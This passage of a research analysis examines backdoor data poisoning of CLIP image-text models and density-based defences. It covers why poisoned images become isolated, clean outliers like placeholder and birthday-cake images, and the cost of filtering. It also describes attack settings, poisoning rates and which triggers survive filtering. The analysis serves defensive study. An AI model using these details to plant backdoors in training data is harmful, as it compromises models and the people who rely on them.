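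This filter searched the whole training set, which contained all 500 poisoned images at the 1 per cent poisoning rate. It would find nothing in the small reference batches from CC3M, because they rarely contain several patched images when only 0.01 per cent of the data is poisoned. If it were run on all of CC3M, it might find CLIP's poisoned images too, along with any large groups of near-duplicate photos.

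### What a caption changes

In CLIP, a replaced caption links an image to the target regardless of what the image shows, as a label does in a supervised classifier. The encoder can lower the loss by responding to the patch and ignoring the rest of the photo, so nothing in the photo has to resemble a banana.

| | Supervised learning | Image-only contrastive learning | CLIP with replaced captions |
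|---|---|---|---|
| What links the trigger to the target | Label | The image's own content | Caption |
| Where poisoned images usually lie | In a cluster apart from clean target images | Among clean target images | Far from most clean images |
| Loss on poisoned images early in training | Falls much faster than on clean images | Falls about as fast as on clean images | Higher than on clean images for a patch, similar for other triggers |

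The best evidence that the training method matters, and not just the trigger, comes from BLTO. Its triggered images overlap with the target class in image-only learning but are isolated in a ResNet-50 CLIP model. However, Huang and colleagues replaced the captions for the CLIP model, so both the training method and the link between the triggered images and the target changed.

BadEncoder, an attack on image-only encoders, also fits this account. The attacker modifies a trained encoder directly, and so can create the link without relying on the content of the poisoned images. *DSBA* (2026) reports that poisoned and clean images form two distinct clusters under this attack.

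The last row of the table complicates the comparison. In supervised learning, separation seems to follow from the same shortcut that makes the loss on poisoned images fall quickly. CLIP's poisoned images are also isolated, but their loss isn't unusually low early on, so isolation can't require learning the trigger quickly. It might still require learning the trigger independently of the content.

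### Do correct captions reduce the isolation?

If CLIP isolates poisoned images because it can match them to their captions without using their content, clean-label poisoning should produce less isolation. In a patched photo of a real banana, both the banana and the patch help match the image to its caption, so the encoder can keep the banana features and still use the patch.

The ResNet-50 results are in the predicted direction. On CC3M, SLOF detects clean-label poison slightly less well than patches with replaced captions. The gap is wider on CC12M, where the AUC is 89.73 per cent for clean-label poison and 99.50 per cent for replaced captions. The clean-label attack used seven times as much poison, but this doesn't explain the gap. When Huang and colleagues raised the rate for replaced captions on CC3M to 0.1 per cent, slightly above the clean-label rate of 0.07 per cent, the AUC rose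 to 100.00 per cent.

But most of the isolation on CC3M remains, whereas in image-only learning, poisoned images that keep their original content mix with the target class. Content that could link an image to the target evidently doesn't prevent isolation if the caption also provides a link. Poisoned images also separate in supervised learning, even with correct labels, possibly because the patch looks the same in every poisoned photo while bananas vary, which makes the patch the more reliable cue.

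The drop could also come from the captions' wording. Template captions are more alike than the ordinary web captions in the clean-label attack, so they may draw their images into a tighter group. A researcher could separate the two causes by patching street photos and giving them real banana captions from the dataset. If the AUC for these samples matched the AUC for samples with template captions, the drop would be due to the image content.

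SLOF also can't show directly whether patched bananas mix with clean ones. Its neighbours come from the whole dataset, and a batch of 2,048 would contain 16 banana photos on average only if CC3M had about 18,000 of them. If it had fewer, many of a patched banana's neighbours would have to be photos of something else. If banana photos in general sat in a sparse region, patched and clean bananas could be thoroughly mixed and still all have high scores.

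The vision transformer provides a partial check because it mostly did not learn the clean-label backdoor. SLOF separated the patched banana photos only weakly in that model, so banana photos were not extreme outliers there. A direct check would be to score clean banana photos in the ResNet-50 model. If they scored as high as the patched ones, the high AUC would come from the subject of the photos and not the poison.

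### Other differences between the experiments

The poisoning rates obviously differ. Li and colleagues poisoned 1 per cent of the images, while a patch attack on CLIP needs only 0.01 per cent. But the rate can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues also tested patches with replaced captions at 1 per cent, and SLOF and k-dist both reached 100.00 per cent. The numbers of poisoned images also differ less than the rates do, since 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images and 0.01 per cent of CC3M is about 230.

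The structure of the data may matter more. A tenth of CIFAR-10 belongs to the target class, so poisoned images have thousands of clean target images to mix with, whereas bananas are a tiny part of CC3M. The training runs also differed in length, with 500 passes through the data for image-only learning, 20 for supervised learning and 30 for CLIP. Li and colleagues leave training on images and text to future work. No published experiment compares all three methods on the same poisoned images.

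Such an experiment would take little compute on CIFAR-10 because the dataset is small. A researcher could add one trigger to the same 500 truck images and train three models: one with labels, one with captions such as "a photo of a truck", and one with images alone. For each model, they would measure k-dist among all images and among trucks only, and the entanglement ratio from both sides. If the captioned model isolated the triggered trucks and the image-only model didn't, the link through text would be the likely cause. If neither isolated them, the isolation in CC3M would more likely depend on its replaced captions, its size or the rarity of its target.

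## Which clean samples also sit in sparse regions?

A high outlier score means that an image is unusual, but not necessarily poisoned. Huang and colleagues ran their detector on CC3M without adding any poisoned samples. The images it flagged included placeholder pictures with unrelated captions and a large group of similar birthday-cake images.

### Placeholders and birthday cakes

The placeholders come from dead links. When a website no longer has a photo, it may serve a standard "image unavailable" picture at the old address, while the dataset keeps the old caption. The resulting mismatch is similar to one an attacker could create by buying an expired domain, but it happens without an attacker.

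Placeholders might end up far from other images because of how the contrastive loss works. The same placeholder can appear with captions about weddings, tractors and football, and training pulls it toward each caption it is paired with and pushes it away from others. If its captions are a random sample of the dataset, these pulls and pushes cancel out on average when the image matches every caption equally well, so the loss doesn't draw it toward any group of photos. But a placeholder might be isolated even with an accurate caption, because a few words on a plain background look very different from a photograph.

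The birthday cakes differ because their caption fits the images. Huang and colleagues found 798 pairs, about 0.03 per cent of CC3M, with similar images and the same caption, "The birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." That is more than three times as many pairs as the patch attack needs.

The cakes can look isolated because a random batch of 2,048 contains only 0.7 of them on average. A tight cluster of poisoned images can look isolated for the same reason.

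### Is the cake a natural backdoor?

A natural backdoor is a trigger-like weakness that a model learns from ordinary training data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies natural backdoors in models of program code, describes how to find them with trigger inversion. The researcher starts from a suspected target and searches for a pattern that makes the model assign other images to that target.

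Huang and colleagues did this for the cake caption on two ResNet-50 models, one of their own and one released by the open-source project OpenCLIP. They added the recovered pattern to ImageNet test photos and the cake caption to the usual 1,000 categories. The attack success rates were 92.38 and 98.92 per cent.

Two comparison searches with the caption "great white shark" found patterns that succeeded 45.37 and 13.09 per cent of the time. Both rates are far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing, so a search can find a fairly effective pattern even for a caption that nobody suspects. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) likewise reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't show that particular training images created a backdoor.

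The cake patterns did much better than the controls, but the comparison was uneven. The cake search started from a cake image, while the shark searches started from random pixels. If the final pattern still looks like a cake, the model may simply be recognising a cake laid over the photo. ImageNet also has categories for tiger sharks and hammerheads, which the model could choose instead of great white shark, but it has no category for birthday cakes. The two control runs also differed by 32 percentage points, so it is hard to say what rate would be normal.

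The model is also less likely to learn a backdoor from the cakes than from a patch. An attacker puts the patch on photos of streets, cats and kitchens, which teaches the model to ignore everything else in the picture. If the 798 images all look much the same, they don't teach the model to respond to a cake and ignore its surroundings.

The test shows that both models have a pattern that sends nearly any photo to the cake caption, but it doesn't show that the 798 pairs are the cause. The project page reports a 98.8 per cent success rate for a ResNet-50 trained on CC12M, apparently the OpenCLIP model, but the 798 pairs were counted in CC3M. For these images to explain that model's behaviour, they or similar ones would have to be in CC12M too.

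Retraining without the cakes would resolve most of this uncertainty. A researcher could delete the 798 pairs from CC3M, train a new model and repeat the search from the same cake image. If the success rate fell to the level of the controls, the cakes would be the likely cause of the higher rate. The researcher should also start the shark search from a shark photo and lay an ordinary cake photo over the test images at the same strength as the recovered pattern.

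### What a flag is worth

Clean outliers matter to a defender because clean images vastly outnumber poisoned ones. Let π be the poisoning rate, TPR the share of poisoned images above the threshold and FPR the share of clean images above it. The odds that a flagged image is poisoned are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

When the patch is used at a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent, the odds that an image is poisoned are 1 to 9,999 before scoring. At the threshold that catches 95 per cent of the poison, a flag multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.0025, or 380, which raises them to about 1 to 26. This agrees with the earlier count for CC3M, in which under 4 per cent of the flagged images were poisoned.

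For the clean-label attack, the false positive rate is 11.23 per cent, and a flag multiplies the odds that an image is poisoned by only about 8.5. Although the attack uses seven times as much poison, only about 0.6 per cent of the flagged images would be poisoned. If clean scores stayed about the same, the patch threshold would still flag thousands of images in an unpoisoned dataset.

A person reviewing the flagged images could do better by looking for repetition. Among the roughly 6,000 images flagged for the patch attack, about 218 with the same chequered square and captions about bananas would be easier to notice as a group than individually. The cake images would also be noticeable as a group. If all 798 of them were above the threshold, they would outnumber the patched images by nearly four to one, and the reviewer would still have to decide which group was an attack.

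### Removing a tenth of the data

Huang and colleagues also tested automatic filtering by removing the 10 per cent of images with the highest DAO scores and training a new model on the rest. The attack success rate fell from 100 to 0 per cent for the patch, but was still 9.6 per cent for the colour filter and 15 per cent for an attack with several targets. Accuracy on clean images changed little.

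This filter removes about 230,000 pairs. With the patch attack, at most 230 of them are poisoned, so at least 99.9 per cent are clean. Removing far fewer pairs would have caught most of the patched images, but a defender who doesn't know the attack has to remove more to be safe. Even 10 per cent may be too little for clean-label poison, because a defender using SLOF would have to remove more than 11 per cent of the clean images to catch 95 per cent of the poison.

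Poisoned images that escaped removal could explain why the colour-filter trigger still worked 9.6 per cent of the time. Any poisoned image that survives the cut scores below about a tenth of the clean ones. If DAO separated these images about as well as SLOF did, with an AUC of at least 99.6 per cent, then at most about 4 per cent of the poisoned images, or 90 of 2,300, can have survived. Ninety images might be enough for a weak backdoor, since Carlini and Terzis found that 75 patched images sometimes had an effect.

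The colour change may also move photos toward the target without any backdoor. Running filtered test photos through a model trained on unpoisoned data would show how often this happens.

The small change in clean accuracy is only weak evidence that the deleted images didn't matter. These models classify about 17 per cent of ImageNet correctly. If accuracy on ten average categories out of the 1,000 fell to zero after filtering, overall accuracy would drop by 0.17 percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs. Losing accuracy on a subject that isn't an ImageNet category wouldn't affect the figure at all.

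### Who bears the cost?

A few images can be enough for CLIP to learn a category. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) counted how often the names of ImageNet categories appear in YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned photos. Twenty-nine names appeared fewer than ten times. A model trained from scratch on the collection reached at least 50 per cent accuracy on 12 of those categories. Its accuracy was 88, 94 and 100 per cent on three categories whose names appeared only three times each.

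These figures don't show what deleting the matching pairs would do. Two categories with no matches reached 48 and 20 per cent, so the model must also learn from related images or from captions that the count missed. But if a category depends on three photos, a filter that removes 10 per cent of the data could easily delete all of them, especially if it removes unusual images first.

Some rare subjects are more likely than others to sit in sparse regions. A photo of an uncommon dog breed probably has many photos of other dogs nearby, even in a batch of 2,048. A rare machine or ceremony that looks like nothing else in the dataset is more likely to have distant neighbours. Removing such photos would mostly harm the people who search for these subjects or whose lives the photos record.

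*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited a common filter that uses OpenAI's CLIP model to choose which image-caption pairs to keep from DataComp CommonPool, a large image-text collection. The filter was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ identity and to non-Western regions, and it widened existing gaps in representation. A density filter works differently, so it wouldn't necessarily exclude the same groups. However, its scores depend on what is common in the dataset, so it could easily have a similar bias. A defender could check for this before deleting anything by comparing removal rates across regions and subjects.

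A filter could remove fewer clean images if it deleted an image only when the outlier score is high and a model trained on other data scores the caption as a poor match. It would then keep rare photos with accurate captions and delete patched street photos with banana captions. But it would also keep clean-label poison, because those captions are correct.

Another option is to keep unusual samples but weaken their influence. In *MultiMem*, Wang, Boenisch and colleagues (2026) studied contrastive models that combine text with images, audio or video. During training, they identified the samples the model had memorised most and added noise to them in later steps. They also tried fine-tuning a trained model on everything except its most memorised samples. The two approaches reduced memorisation by up to 20 per cent and improved retrieval by up to 8 per cent. The researchers were trying to improve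 generalisation, though, and CleanCLIP's failures against striped and text triggers suggest that generic alterations won't remove every backdoor.

### Memorising a wrong caption

Memorisation offers another way to study unusual pairs, because a model can learn a pair individually instead of through a general pattern. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measured this in CLIP by comparing a model f that trained on a pair with a model g that didn't. For an image I and its caption T, they first define an alignment score:

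$$A(f, I, T) = \mathrm{sim}_f(I,T) - \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathrm{sim}_f(I,t) - \mathbb{E}_{i}\,\mathrm{sim}_f(i,T)$$

The two averages are over unrelated captions t and unrelated images i. The memorisation score, CLIPMem, is A(f, I, T) − A(g, I, T), rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose f gives a pair a similarity of 0.35, g gives it 0.15, and all the averages are 0.05. The alignment scores are then 0.25 and 0.05, so CLIPMem is 0.20 before rescaling. An easy pair scores near zero because g, which was not trained on the pair, aligns its image and caption nearly as well as f does.

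They trained vision transformers on COCO, a dataset of captioned photos, and shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 pairs whose memorisation they measured. The average memorisation score was 0.586 for the shuffled pairs and 0.440 for the rest. In unaltered data, the most memorised pairs also tended to have wrong or vague captions, followed by pairs with atypical images. The same was true when they trained on about 7 million pairs from YFCC100M, a collection of user-uploaded photos, and showed each pair only once. One of the ten most memorised YFCC100M captions was "Day Four set here. Entire Japan collection here."

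Mismatched pairs also take longer to learn. *Differential-informed Sample Selection Accelerates Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) tracked image-caption similarity during training on CC3M and found that the model learned clean patterns first and memorised noisy pairs later. Early in training, the patched pairs from Huang and colleagues also had a higher loss than most clean pairs. That higher loss may therefore come from the wrong captions and have little to do with the patch.

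Wang and colleagues removed the pairs with the highest memorisation scores, retrained the model, and tested it by training a simple ImageNet classifier on its embeddings. On COCO, accuracy rose as they removed up to about 100 pairs. At some point between 400 and 800 removals, it fell below the accuracy they got by removing the same number at random. On a sample of 75,000 pairs from CC3M, this happened between 1,600 and 3,200 removals, roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the sample.

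Wang and colleagues suggest that the first samples removed mostly have wrong captions, which harm the model, while later ones are atypical but valid examples that help it. To check this, they flipped the labels of 200 images in a supervised classifier's training data, and accuracy peaked when they had removed about 200 memorised images. If outlier scores ranked pairs much as memorisation does, removing 10 per cent of CC3M would go well past the point where removal stops helping. But no one has shown that they do, and Huang and colleagues saw little change in accuracy after removing that much.

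### A wrong caption doesn't always isolate the image

A memorised image can still sit in a dense region. Training can match a photo to a wrong caption by moving the photo's embedding, the caption's embedding or both. Wang and colleagues found more memorisation in the text encoder than in the image encoder. If training mostly moves the caption's embedding, the photo's embedding stays among those of similar photos, and a detector that scores images will miss it. Template captions for a patch attack are harder to move this way because they all describe bananas, as do many clean captions.

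Research on finding wrong captions suggests that many mislabelled photos stay in ordinary neighbourhoods. *LEMoN* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a train photo captioned "This is a plane from the front view". Its detector finds the photo's nearest neighbours among other images and checks whether those neighbours' captions resemble the photo's own. It also finds captions similar to the photo's and compares their images with the train. The final score combines both results with the distance between the photo and its caption.

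This method depends on the train photo being near other photos that show what it really shows. If the wrong caption had moved it into an empty region, we could learn little about it from its neighbours' captions. On three of four captioning datasets, the method was better than every alternative that needed no extra training, by up to 6.3 percentage points of AUC. These results mostly come from encoders trained on other data, so the wrong captions could not have moved the images. Zhang and colleagues report that an encoder trained from scratch on the mislabelled dataset can also be good enough. They didn't measure k-dist, but this suggests that wrong captions don't generally move photos far from similar ones.

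The placeholders combine several unusual features, so they don't settle the question. They have the wrong captions, they don't look like photographs, and the same picture may recur many times. The cakes score high without wrong captions, but they recur too. So do the copies in targeted poisoning, which SLOF detects almost perfectly even though they contain no trigger. Repetition may therefore matter in all three cases, as long as the repeated images are too rare to fill a reference batch.

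### Testing the trigger, the caption and rarity separately

The published experiments never change the trigger and the caption independently on the same photos. A controlled experiment could do this with 230 random photos from CC3M and four separately trained models:

| | Original caption | Banana caption |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | Ordinary photos | Wrong caption only |
| Patch | Trigger only | Standard patch attack |

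Everything else in the dataset would stay the same. After training, the researcher would use each model to score the 230 photos against the same clean reference images. If a wrong caption is enough to isolate an image, the unpatched photos with banana captions should have high scores. If an odd visual feature is enough, the patched photos with their original captions should have high scores, even though nothing links the patch to bananas. If only the standard attack produced high scores, isolation would depend on the model learning to link the patch to bananas.

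The patch-only group would also help interpret the clean-label results, where the trigger always appears with captions about the target. In the patch-only group, the patch appears with captions on many subjects, so nothing in the training data links it to any one of them.

A planted patch is always both rare and artificial, so testing the effect of rarity alone requires another experiment. The researcher could pick a subject with thousands of photos in CC3M, such as lighthouses, delete all but 230 of them, and train a fifth model on the remaining data. The 230 photos would keep their accurate captions. If they scored much higher in this model than in the model trained on the full dataset, rarity alone would be producing some of the sparsity.
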